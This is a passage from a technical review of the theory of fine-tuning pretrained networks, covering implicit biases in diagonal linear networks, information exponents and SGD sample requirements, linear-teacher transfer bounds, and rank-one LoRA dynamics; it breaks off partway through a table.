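At b = 0, the penalty on a new coordinate is 38 times the penalty on an inherited one, so fine-tuning adds new coordinates only if they are needed to fit the data. The last column shows how the penalty affects the choice among inherited coordinates. A factor of 4 means that the penalty squares them, which favors solutions that use many. A factor of 2 would mean that it adds up their absolute values, which favors solutions that use few. Lowering b makes the network more selective among its inherited coordinates, but it also shrinks the ratio of the new-coordinate penalty to the inherited one, from 66 in the top row to about 3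 in the bottom row.

### Sparsity against dependence on pretraining

This conflict holds for every choice of starting weights. Lippl and Lindsey measure it with two numbers. The order of the penalty is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the coefficient grows by 1%. It is 1 for a penalty on absolute values and 2 for a penalty on squares. The dependence on pretraining is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%. It ranges from 0, where the pretrained coefficient has no effect, to −1.

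Doubling both β and p doubles the penalty, so a 1% rise in p changes the penalty by (1 − order)%. Since p grows at most in proportion to the pretrained coefficient, the size of the dependence can't exceed the order minus 1. A penalty of order 1.3, as in the bottom row of the table, can have a dependence no stronger than −0.3. In Lippl and Lindsey's special case, the order and the dependence always add up to 1, and Anguita and colleagues prove that in general the sum lies between 1 and 2. Full sparsity and full dependence on pretraining would add up to 0, so no starting weights can give both.

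Within this limit, Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes and compare them on three kinds of task:

| Regime | Penalty | Starting weights | Best of the four when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of absolute values | b near −1, γ near 0 | The tasks share no coordinates |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient | c near 0, b near 1 | The tasks use the same coordinates |
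| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squares | c or γ very large | None of the three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Small c and γ, intermediate b | The new task uses a few of the old coordinates |

A large c or γ erases the benefit of pretraining because it makes all coordinates fast, including those that pretraining never used. The last regime is probably the most relevant to practice, since broad pretraining should teach many more features than any new task needs. Lippl and Lindsey had already found this regime and called it nested feature selection. Shrinking all the weights after pretraining could move their diagonal networks into it.

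Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new data using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They checked the predictions by training diagonal networks with 5,000 coordinates, and the measured errors agreed well. When pretraining had too few examples to learn its own task perfectly, a negative b could help even if both tasks used the same coordinates, because it left fine-tuning freer to correct mistakes from pretraining.

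Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of b to the first layer, which they say stays comparatively small even after pretraining when b is very negative. When c is small, the formula implies a different reason. The difference between the squared weights of the two layers stays fixed at bc, so both layers end pretraining at almost the same size whatever b was. At b = −0.99 and the settings above, an inherited coordinate's first-layer weights end at about 1.34 and −1.17. These weights are large, but the reset adds them together and leaves only 0.18. So in this part of the theory, the effect of the relative scale depends on the reset, an artificial step that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include, and experiments are needed to show whether the effect is relevant to other networks.

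### Tests on image classifiers

In the CIFAR-100 experiment mentioned earlier, with its 98/2 split of the classes, Anguita and colleagues represented each of the three quantities by a change to ResNet-18. For the relative scale, they multiplied the starting weights of every stage except the last by a factor κ. For the overall scale, they multiplied all the starting weights, and for γ, they rescaled the final classification layer after pretraining. They split the classes at random and, according to the main text, repeated this fifty times, although the appendix gives 30 random seeds for each curve.

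As the theory predicts, a κ below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning, a larger overall scale reduced it, and a smaller final layer helped with an intermediate number of examples. But accuracy did not always follow the order of the κ values, and the differences between neighbouring values were not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that smaller early layers help, but does not show the smooth dependence on κ in the formula.

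It also can't separate the causes cleanly, since shrinking the early layers lowers the overall scale too. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations and so cancels much of the direct effect of smaller weights. Some of the benefit may come from how the optimiser responds to smaller weights. Anguita and colleagues suggest that optimiser dynamics may also explain the inconsistent order.

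In the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, fine-tuning should reduce the number of directions over which the activations vary, and nearly all the remaining directions should come from pretraining. The last stage of the ResNet showed this pattern under all three changes. The benefit of a small κ also persisted with another optimiser, a 60/40 split of the classes, and fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers. In a one-layer Transformer trained on modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), smaller starting weights in the input layer generally lowered the error too.

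Lippl and Lindsey had used the same 98/2 design to test their own remedy, shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning. This improved ResNet-18's accuracy, but in a Vision Transformer, an image model built from attention layers, rescaling the weights in either direction reduced accuracy. Their measurements suggest that fine-tuning already selected among this model's inherited features, but their theory of shallow networks can't explain why the two architectures differ.

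### Keeping the pretrained coefficients

In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion start fine-tuning from the pretrained coefficients, without the reset, and use one pair of weights per coordinate. They study the limit in which the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, so μ is close to zero.

The equation for the total push shows what this changes. Suppose the new task needs a coefficient of 1 and μ is one millionth:

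| Pretrained coefficient | Total push needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 14.2 |

A coefficient that starts at zero responds very slowly and has to double many times, while one that starts at 0.5 already responds quickly. A coefficient with the wrong sign has to shrink almost to zero, where it also responds slowly, and then grow again with the correct sign.

Declèves and colleagues prove that the penalty, divided by ½ ln(1/μ), approaches a simple limit as μ goes to zero. In that limit, the penalty on a new coefficient is its absolute value. The penalty on an inherited coefficient is zero if it keeps its sign, however much its size changes, and twice its absolute value if it changes sign. The size of the pretrained coefficient appears only in a correction that becomes negligible in comparison.

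This rule determines how many examples fine-tuning needs. Let s be the number of coordinates that matter for the new task, m the number of these that are either missing from the pretrained model or present with the wrong sign, and f₀ the number of inherited false positives, which are coordinates that pretraining used but the new task does not. With Gaussian inputs and exact labels, gradient flow recovers the true coefficients with high probability if n is at least a constant times

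s + f₀ + m log d,

plus a small term for the probability of failure.

The proof compares the true coefficients with any other vector that fits the data. Their difference, h, is orthogonal to every training input. Switching to the other vector lowers the penalty by at most twice the total size of h on the m coordinates still to be learned, and raises it by the total size of h on the coordinates that neither task uses. A theorem in *Recovery Analysis for Weighted ℓ₁-Minimization Using a Null Space Property* (Mansour and Saab, 2014) implies that, with this many random inputs, the total size of h on the m coordinates is at most a third of its total size on the unused ones. The decrease is therefore at most two thirds of the increase, so every other solution has a higher penalty.

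For d = 10,000 and s = 50, the natural logarithm of d is about 9.2. If pretraining supplies 45 of the relevant coordinates with the right signs and nothing else, m is 5 and the formula gives 50 + 46 = 96. If it supplies none, m is 50 and the formula gives about 510. The ratio suggests that fine-tuning needs about one-fifth as many examples in the first case, though 96 and 510 are not actual numbers of examples because the formula omits an unknown constant.

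Each missing coordinate adds about nine to the total because fine-tuning has to find it among 10,000 candidates. An inherited false positive adds only one because fine-tuning just has to determine its value. A wrong sign adds as much as a missing coordinate, so a model that inherited all 50 coordinates with the wrong signs would again need 510. If pretraining had used 50 irrelevant coordinates and no relevant ones, the requirement would rise to 560, slightly more than when starting from nothing.

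### Noisy labels and early stopping

When the labels contain noise, a network that fits them exactly also fits the noise, so training has to stop earlier. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes how training proceeds from vanishingly small weights. The coefficients barely change for long periods, then jump from one sparse solution to the next. In simple datasets, the solution gains the relevant coordinates one after another.

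Declèves and colleagues adapt this description to a pretrained start. In units of ½ ln(1/μ), a missing relevant coordinate needs a total push of 1 to become active, and a relevant coordinate with the wrong sign needs a push of 2. Irrelevant coordinates that pretraining did not use also need a push of 1, but only noise and chance correlations push them. With enough data, the relevant coordinates reach their required totals first. If training stops at that point, the network contains every relevant coordinate and no new irrelevant ones.

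Their theorem for this case assumes that the relevant coefficients are of similar size and that the noise is not too strong. It asks for more examples than the noiseless one, of order

s + f₀ + m² + m f₀ + m log d.

They suspect that the terms m² and m f₀ come from their method of proof and could be removed. They also give a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true coordinates, but setting its threshold requires an upper bound on m + f₀. The rule stops training when the push on the next coordinate to become active is so weak that noise could explain it.

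Stopping late can greatly increase test error. In one simulation with 300 coordinates, of which 40 mattered, the error was lowest after 33 jumps. After 285 jumps, it was more than 2,000 times higher, and 297 coefficients were non-zero.

### Comparison with an explicit penalty

A statistician who knew which coordinates pretraining had used could use an explicit penalty instead of relying on an implicit bias. The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the weighted Lasso gives a smaller penalty to coordinates that are likely to matter. In *Weighted ℓ₁ Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Prior Information*, Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues (2009) calculated the best weights for a signal whose coordinates fall into two groups, one more likely to be non-zero than the other.

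Declèves and colleagues use a weighted Lasso as their benchmark. It pays the logarithm of about d for each missing coordinate, and for each inherited one only the logarithm of the number of coordinates that pretraining used. The formulas give the following values for d = 10,000, s = 50 and a pretrained model without false positives or wrong signs, again with constants dropped:

| Missing coordinates | Fine-tuning, exact labels | Fine-tuning, noisy labels, early stopping | Weighted Lasso, noisy labels |
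|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 120 | 220 |
| 20 | 230 | 630 | 290 |
| 50 | 510 | 3,000 | 460 |

In the last row nothing is inherited, so the weighted Lasso becomes an ordinary Lasso. The omitted constants could change where one method overtakes the other, but the guarantee for fine-tuning clearly worsens faster as more coordinates go missing. A simulation with 260 coordinates, 20 of them relevant, showed the same tendency. Early-stopped fine-tuning nearly always found exactly the right set when few coordinates were missing, but its success rate dropped sharply as more went missing, while the weighted Lasso's declined more gradually. The simulation used the idealised sequence of jumps for fine-tuning, so it didn't test gradient descent with ordinary step sizes.

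The weighted Lasso and fine-tuning differ most in how they treat inherited false positives. The weighted Lasso still applies a small penalty to every inherited coordinate, which is enough to push the irrelevant ones to exactly zero. Fine-tuning doesn't penalize an inherited coordinate that keeps its sign, whether or not it is relevant. If the labels are exact, enough data will still force the irrelevant coordinates to zero, because no other value fits. If the labels are noisy, the best fit nearly always gives an irrelevant coordinate a small coefficient, and the implicit penalty doesn't remove it.

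Even if training sets such a coordinate to zero, a tiny push can make it nonzero again. Declèves and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the final set contains all the relevant coordinates, possibly along with some inherited false ones. They note that more data would not in general rule out the false coordinates. More data does shrink the error they cause. If a base model has learned to associate zebras with grassland, the theory suggests that fine-tuning may keep a small part of that association even when the new photographs don't support it, though this example extrapolates well beyond Gaussian inputs and diagonal networks.

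### Why signs matter in one theory and sizes in the other

Anguita and colleagues find that the size of a pretrained coefficient matters and its sign does not, while Declèves and colleagues find the reverse. Both results can hold because the reset changes what fine-tuning inherits.

After a reset, an inherited coefficient of 3 and one of −3 both become zero, with equally large first-layer weights. Both can then move quickly in either direction, so the old sign has no influence. The old size still matters, because it determines how large those weights are and so how fast the coefficient moves. Anguita and colleagues chose the reset partly because, without it, the network would also favour the old signs, which would make the effect of shared coordinates harder to see.

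Without a reset, the coefficient starts on one side of zero and has to pass through the slow region to reach the other. As μ shrinks, the time this takes grows without limit, while the time needed to move from 0.5 to 1, or from 3 to 1, stays fixed. The limiting rule therefore depends only on the coefficient's starting sign, though its starting size still has some effect at any realistic μ.

The theories agree that as the starting weights of unused coordinates shrink, the difficulty of using an inherited coordinate becomes negligible compared with that of using a new one. Which theory better describes a real network probably depends on what happens to the output layer. Attaching a new classification layer to an image model is closer to the reset, since it discards the old answers and keeps the features. A language model that continues training with its own output layer starts from its old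 answers, so reversing its mistakes may be harder than filling its gaps.

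## How initial overlap with the target sets the cost of finding it

In a diagonal network, each candidate feature is an input coordinate. In most networks, the target feature can point in any direction, and training has to turn a neuron towards it. The gradient that turns the neuron can be extremely weak at first, depending on the neuron's starting overlap with the target and the shape of the target function.

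### The information exponent

The single-index model y = g(u·x) with Gaussian inputs separates these two influences. If the student is a single neuron g(w·x) with the correct g and a unit weight vector w, its average error depends only on the overlap z = w·u.

To calculate this error, theorists split g into Hermite polynomials, a series of standard shapes that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. Apart from scaling, the first four are s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and s⁴ − 6s² + 3. If g contains an amount cₖ of the k-th polynomial, the average squared error is

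2c₁²(1 − z) + 2c₂²(1 − z²) + 2c₃²(1 − z³) + …,

plus a constant for any noise in the labels. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, derived this formula and defined the information exponent p as the order of the first non-zero term.

The function g(s) = s³ has p = 1 because it equals (s³ − 3s) + 3s, which includes a multiple of the first polynomial, s. Subtracting 3s leaves s³ − 3s, which has p = 3. Near z = 0, the error falls in proportion to z for the first function and to z³ for the second. At an overlap of z = 0.01, z³ is one millionth.

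### How long the search takes

Gradient descent changes the overlap in proportion to the slope of the error, so while z is small and positive,

dz/dt ∝ z^(p−1).

The overlap grows at a constant rate for p = 1 and exponentially for p = 2. For larger p, integrating the equation shows that the time needed to reach a substantial overlap is proportional to z0^−(p−2), where z0 is the starting overlap.

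When p = 4, this escape time is 1/z0² in suitable units. A random start in 10,000 dimensions has z0 of about 0.01, so it takes about 10,000 units to escape. Raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 7,500 of those units. If pretraining has narrowed the target to a known subspace of 100 dimensions, a random direction in it has an overlap of about 0.1, and the escape takes about 100 units. Starting from an overlap of 0.5, it takes about 4 units.

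These times apply when training follows the average error exactly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Most of the theorems here concern online SGD, which takes one step on each example and never reuses it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples, n. With a step size of δ/d, the escape takes about (d/δ) × z0^−(p−2) steps.

Larger steps would save examples, but noise limits their size. The gradient from a single example has a squared length of about d, nearly all of it in directions that have nothing to do with the target. Each step therefore adds a random movement of squared length δ²/d, and after n steps these add up to nδ²/d. If the total exceeds about 1, the noise has turned the neuron in a random direction and its overlap is lost. Staying below that limit requires a δ no larger than about z0^(p−2), which gives

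n ≈ d × z0^−2(p−2).

A larger initial overlap shrinks the second factor but not the first, because the noise acts in all d dimensions wherever the neuron starts. Even from an overlap of 0.5, training has to determine nearly d numbers to locate the target.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the three starts in the example need about 10¹², 10⁸ and 160,000 examples. Restricting the training itself to the 100-dimensional subspace would also lower the first factor, reducing the second start's requirement from 10⁸ to about a million examples.

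For a random start, the formula gives d^(p−1) examples. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online SGD needs this many when p is at least 3, and that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that, for any p of at least 2, the share of examples used after the initial search shrinks to zero as d grows. In simulations with 3,000 input coordinates, they used 90 million examples to learn s³ − 3s from random starts, but 1.5 million were plenty when the initial overlap was 0.5.

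The sign of the starting overlap can also matter. If p is odd, z^(p−1) is positive on both sides of zero, so a neuron with a negative overlap moves towards zero and stalls there. With p = 3, training would first erase an inherited overlap of −0.5, then have to search from near zero. If g is an even function such as s², the directions u and −u fit equally well, so the sign doesn't matter. A wide network with random weights mostly avoids this problem because about half its neurons start with a positive overlap.

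### Overlap from unlabelled data or a related task

Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, study two ways in which pretraining can supply the overlap. One uses unlabelled data. The inputs have variance 1 + λ along a unit vector v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it, and v has overlap η with the target. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, can estimate v from slightly more than order d unlabelled inputs. The estimate becomes the neuron's starting weights.

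If η is large enough for the given g and λ, online SGD from the PCA start recovers the target with slightly more than order d labelled examples. From a random start, it needs at least order d² examples if g is, for instance, a Hermite polynomial of order 3 or higher. In a simulation with d = 1,000, g(s) = s³ − 3s, λ = 1 and η = 0.45, SGD reached the target within 1.5 million steps from the PCA start but made little or no progress from the random start.

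Training from scratch fails with any number of examples when v is the target itself (η = 1), for all the step sizes that the theorem covers. Turning the neuron towards v makes w·x vary more, so the student's outputs become larger before they match the labels. For g(s) = s³ − 3s and λ = 0.5, the error near z = 0 is a constant plus about 9z² − 47z³. It rises until z reaches about 0.13 and then falls, so a neuron that starts below this point slides back to zero. In the simulation, a neuron that started at 0.1 lost its overlap and one that started at 0.25 found the target.

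This extreme case is artificial, since PCA alone has already solved the task, but it shows that a small positive overlap can be useless when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Jones-McCormick and colleagues note that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found a similar failure in 2023 and proposed correcting it by rescaling the gradient. The initial overlap with the target also doesn't always determine the outcome. In the simulation with η = 0.45, two neurons that started with an overlap of 0.25 behaved very differently because their components orthogonal to the target differed.

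The other source of overlap is a related labelled task. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions, and training on the related task has produced a vector whose overlap with the target is of order d^−ζ, with ζ between 0 and ½. Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove that online SGD then succeeds with slightly more than d^(1 + 2ζ(p−2)) examples, which is the formula above with z0 = d^−ζ. For p = 4 and ζ = ¼, the number of examples needed falls from about d³ to about d². For p = 2 the related task reduces the number by only a logarithmic factor, and for p = 1 it doesn't reduce it at all, because a random start already needs few examples.

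The theory takes the overlap as given, but pretraining does not always provide any, as in Dayi and Chen's rank-one teachers. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the overlap between the target and the dominant direction of the data to study training on a weaker model's labels.

### Cheaper searches from scratch

Part of pretraining's advantage in these theorems comes from comparing it with training from scratch by online SGD, which is inefficient. Online SGD learns about the target only through correlations between the labels and functions of the input. If those correlations vanish at low orders, transforming the labels can restore them. For example, the square of s³ − 3s has a nonzero second Hermite coefficient, so squaring the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any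 transformation of the labels can achieve, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial g.

SGD can transform the labels without being explicitly programmed to. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network that takes two steps on the same batch of examples. The first step shifts a neuron's weights by an amount proportional to y times x. In the second step, w·x for the same example has therefore shifted in proportion to y, so the gradient contains y² and higher powers of y.

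They prove that a two-layer network trained in this way, one layer after the other, can learn any polynomial single-index target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulation with s³ − 3s, a network that reused its data reached a low test error with roughly d examples, while online SGD had not begun to align with the target after more than d² examples.

Reusing batches greatly weakens the case for a good start. For the polynomial s⁴ − 6s² + 3 in 10,000 dimensions, it lowers the number of examples needed from a random start from about 10¹² to some multiple of 10,000. Online SGD starting from an overlap of 0.5 needs a number of the same order, so for polynomial targets pretraining may reduce the number of examples only by constant and logarithmic factors.

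However, reusing data helps only if the steps are large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that as the first step on each batch shrinks, the powers of y become too weak to matter and the number of samples needed returns to d^(p−1). They get a similar improvement without reusing data by giving the output layer a large enough learning rate. Fine-tuning often passes over its data several times, but usually with small steps, so it isn't obvious which sample requirement applies.

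Another method starts from scratch and never raises the neuron's overlap with the target. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, add so much random noise to the training that the weights wander over the whole sphere and stay almost perpendicular to the target. For odd p, averaging the weights over the whole path still reveals the target direction. For even p, positive and negative overlaps cancel, so the method averages the products of pairs of weights instead. It needs about d^(p/2) examples, with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. For p = 4, that is d² rather than d³.

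Plain SGD itself does not seem able to find the target more efficiently. Earlier lower bounds applied to SGD restricted to unit-length weights, or to idealised algorithms that receive averages over the data with some error. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* summarises the bounds for these idealised algorithms.

The 2026 paper gives a bound of d^(p/2) examples for algorithms that can use only correlations with the labels. For algorithms that can also transform the labels, the generative exponent replaces p. Neither bound falls below order d. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) derives related bounds for targets with several directions by bounding the difficulty of an easier problem, detecting that such directions exist.

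Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, remove both restrictions. They prove that ordinary SGD from a standard random start needs about d^(p−1) fresh examples, and at least about d, to learn the target. The proof covers two-layer networks and, if the gradients behave well enough, deep ones. It uses a loss that rewards correlation with the labels and shows that the weights move almost like a random walk until they happen to align with the target. Because the theorem assumes the starting weights carry no information about the target, it places no such limit on fine-tuning.

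Any algorithm needs about d examples unless it has prior information, such as the sparsity of the targets in diagonal networks. A base model that restricts the target to a small subspace could also reduce the number needed below d, if training uses the restriction.

### Similar tasks and similar features

In practice, nobody knows a pretrained neuron's overlap with the target in advance. An obvious substitute is a measure of how similar the old and new tasks are, and linear networks are simple enough that we can work out which measures succeed.

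*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) starts with ordinary linear regression. The pretrained model has exactly the source task's coefficients, β_S. The new task has coefficients β_T and n noiseless training examples, fewer than the number of coordinates. Gradient descent can change the coefficients only along directions that the training inputs span, so the fine-tuned model matches β_T in those directions and keeps β_S in all others. Its error on new data therefore depends on the difference between β_T and β_S in the directions the training inputs do not span, weighted by how much the inputs vary along them.

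Two target tasks at the same distance from the source can therefore differ in difficulty. In a simulation with 1,000 coordinates, the inputs varied five times as much along 50 directions as along the rest. With very few examples, fine-tuning did better if the source and target differed only in the low-variance directions. With more examples, it did better if they differed only in the 50 high-variance directions, and in that case the error vanished well before the number of examples reached 1,000. Shachaf and colleagues also took classifiers trained on one pair of handwritten digits and fine-tuned them on another pair. With 15 training examples, their bound, which accounts for the variances, explained 89% of the variation in error, compared with 68% for the plain distance between the coefficients.

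Depth changes the relevant measure again. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices, so its output is still linear in x, but training rescales the part of β_S that it keeps. In the limit of infinitely many layers, if the weights were balanced across layers before pretraining, the error depends on the angle between β_S and β_T rather than the distance between them. If β_T = 3β_S, such a network learns the new task from a single example, while a one-layer model keeps the wrong scale in every unseen direction.

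In the same theory, a first layer pretrained from tiny weights passes on only the source direction. If that layer stays frozen during fine-tuning, the network can learn only multiples of the old function, however many examples it gets.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, compare fine-tuning with training from scratch in the same kind of network. The source and target vectors both have length 1 and overlap z, and pretraining on unlimited data leaves the network with a single feature, the source direction. With noiseless labels, many Gaussian inputs and n < d, their formulas give these errors:

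| Examples | Overlap z | From scratch | Fine-tuning all layers | Training only the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| 0.1d | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.5d | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.5d | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Training only the output layer leaves an error of at least 1 − z², the part of the target that lies outside the inherited feature. Fine-tuning all the layers beats training from scratch only if z is above ½. In directions the training examples don't cover, a network trained from scratch predicts zero, so its error is proportional to the squared length of β_T, which is 1. A fine-tuned network keeps its pretrained predictions in those directions, so its error is proportional to the squared distance between the pretrained and target vectors, 2 − 2z. With more than d examples, the training data cover every direction and pretraining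 makes no difference.

This threshold contrasts with the nonlinear case, where raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.1 shortened the search by a factor of 10,000. A linear target has an information exponent of 1, so finding it takes hardly any search, and a mostly wrong inherited direction only adds errors that the data cannot correct.

Tahir and colleagues also show why the distance between two datasets can fail to predict how well transfer works. Suppose the new labels are 100 times the old ones, with the same amount of noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ, is enormous, yet changing one output weight solves the new task. In their experiments on linear networks, neither this divergence nor the Wasserstein distance, another common measure, was smaller when transfer worked better.

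They then tested the feature-based account on two-layer ReLU networks. The target teacher had 100 neurons, and the source teacher lacked some of them. They estimated how many examples training from scratch would need to overtake retraining the output layer, using the measured error of training from scratch and the part of the target function that the pretrained features could not express. The estimates became more accurate as the number of examples grew. With pretraining between the lazy and rich regimes, retraining the output layer could avoid falling behind altogether, probably because pretraining left the network with features that the source task alone did not require.

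## Low-rank weight changes and the direction they recover

Engineers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a few input directions. If a new task depends on a single target feature, a few directions could be enough, but training still has to find the right ones.

### What low rank restricts

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W, which has one row per neuron, and adds a trained matrix BA to it. The r rows of A are input directions, and B sets how far each neuron's weights shift along each of them. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model's outputs initially match the base model's exactly. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

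The rank limits how many directions the neurons can shift along, but not how far they shift, because the entries of B can grow to any size. In the earlier two-neuron example, the rank-one change had ten times the norm of the original weights.

Because A and B multiply each other, the loss is not convex even when the network is linear in its weights, so gradient descent could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) rule this out for lazy training, in which the tangent kernel stays fixed. As Dayi and Chen summarise it, the linearised loss on N examples has a global minimum of rank about √N, and every local minimum is global. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, add that the result requires LoRA's own rank to be at least of order √N. Ignoring constants, that means a rank of 8 for 64 examples and 316 for 100,000, so the theorem doesn't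 explain why very low ranks work on large datasets. It also covers only the training loss, which can be low even if fine-tuning hasn't recovered the target feature.

### A new direction shared by all the neurons

Dayi and Chen study rank-one changes outside the lazy regime. Their teacher is

f*(x) = λᵀσ((W + ξcuᵀ)x),

where λ holds the k output weights and, as before, the inherited features wᵢ have length 1 and are orthogonal to u. In their theorems, each cᵢ is +1/√k or −1/√k at random, so every neuron shifts by the same distance, ξ/√k, either along u or against it.

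With 100 neurons, ξ = 1 turns each neuron by about 6 degrees, ξ = 5 by 27 degrees and ξ = 1,000 by more than 89 degrees. The lazy regime corresponds to small ξ. When ξ is very large, every neuron points along u or −u, so almost nothing of the inherited features remains and the student has to learn a single-index model from scratch.

The student is given everything about the teacher except c and u. In place of c, it uses a fixed vector ĉ with a random sign for each neuron, and in place of u, it starts with a random unit vector û orthogonal to the inherited features. Online SGD then trains only û. Each step leaves out the gradient's components along the inherited features and û, then rescales û to length 1.

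A sufficiently accurate û makes c easy to learn, even though about half the signs in the frozen ĉ are wrong. One can build a network with two copies of each neuron, one shifted along û and one against it, and train only the output layer to select between them.

### Why the inherited weights give an early signal

Let m be the overlap between û and u, which starts at about 1/√d. In a search from scratch, the gradient at such a small overlap depends heavily on the target's information exponent. In fine-tuning, the student's neurons already resemble the teacher's because both contain the same wᵢ, even though no inherited feature overlaps with u.

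Write s for ξ²/k, the squared shift of each neuron. After rescaling to unit length, the overlap between teacher neuron i and student neuron i is

(1 + sm)/(1 + s) if the guessed sign is right, and (1 − sm)/(1 + s) if it is wrong.

If the activation is the p-th Hermite polynomial, the average error depends on the p-th power of this overlap. From scratch, that power is mᵖ, which is almost flat near m = 0. With the inherited weights, expanding (1 + sm)ᵖ gives 1 + psm + …, which has a linear term for every p. The table compares the slopes at m = 0.01 for neurons that shift by half their length, so that s = 0.25:

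| Order p | Slope from scratch | Slope with inherited weights and the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.000004 | 0.41 |

As d grows, a random start has a smaller m, so the slope when training from scratch shrinks for every p above 1, while the slope with inherited weights hardly changes.

Neurons with the wrong sign have the opposite slope and cancel much of this signal, but rarely all of it. Among k random guesses, the numbers of right and wrong signs typically differ by about √k, or about 10 when k = 100. If the output weights have similar sizes, the more common sign determines whether the early gradient pushes û towards u or −u. Both count as recovery because they give the same line. If the activation has a linear component, as ReLU does, pairs of different neurons also contribute, and the typical signal grows from order √k to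 order k.

Averaged over the data, the overlap m changes at the rate h(m)(1 − m²), where h combines the contributions of all the neurons. Dayi and Chen prove that, with high probability over the random signs, |h(m)| stays above half its starting value as long as m has the same sign as h(0), so the overlap does not plateau along the way. A random start has the correct sign half the time. If the sign is wrong, one can rerun the algorithm from −û.

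### How many examples this takes

For orthogonal inherited features and ξ equal to a small constant times √k, online SGD reaches a squared overlap of at least 1 − ε with u after about

dk⁴/ε⁴

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The more detailed version of the theorem removes one factor of k for activations with a linear component. With d = 2,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁴, so it is useless for planning an experiment. What matters is that the requirement grows only in proportion to d whatever the activation, whereas online SGD from scratch needs about d^(p−1) examples when the information exponent p is at least 3.

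A second theorem drops the assumption that the inherited features are orthogonal and requires only that no two of them overlap by more than 1 − (log k)/√k in absolute value, which is about 0.54 for 100 neurons. It needs about dk³/ε⁴ examples and applies only when ξ is about 1, where each neuron shifts by 1/√k. Even then, a linear approximation could not reduce the error below some fixed level. Dayi and Chen suggest that the theorem describes the later stage of fine-tuning, when gradient descent refines what lazy training has found.

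They also construct tasks on which fine-tuning provably beats training from scratch. The activation is the p-th Hermite polynomial for some p above 2, and the inherited features overlap by exactly the amounts that make the shifted neurons orthogonal to one another. Fine-tuning recovers u from order d examples for fixed k and ε. An algorithm that learns from scratch using only correlations with the labels needs order d^(p/2) queries or an accuracy of d^(−p/4), which corresponds to roughly d^(p/2) examples. Like the similar bounds in the previous section, this bound doesn't cover methods that transform the labels.

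### Simulations beyond the assumptions

The proofs leave out much of what LoRA does in practice. In simulations with ReLU neurons, d = 2,000 and k = 50, Dayi and Chen let the entries of c differ in size and trained û and ĉ together. û's overlap with u followed the same kind of curve as when ĉ was frozen, and training was roughly twice as fast. When ξ was of order √k, ĉ stayed far from c until û was fairly close to u. A linearised network could not reach a low loss on this task.

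Sigmoid, quadratic and third-order Hermite activations also showed no early plateau. With the third-order activation, the plateau returned when the researchers made ξ very large. They expect this to happen near ξ = d^(1/4)√k, which is about 25 for the 1,000 dimensions and 20 neurons they used. At that value, the inherited part of the overlap between matching neurons, 1/(1 + s), falls to about 1/√d, no more than a random start would provide.

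### When the target overlaps with inherited features

If u is not orthogonal to the inherited features, the labels may not determine it at all. Dayi and Chen show this with two quadratic neurons, σ(z) = z², whose inherited weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Simpler numbers than theirs make the same point:

| | Shift direction | Shift of each neuron | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | (1, 0) | −1 and 2 | (0, 0) and (2, 1) |
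| Teacher 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and −2 | (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.2, −0.6) |

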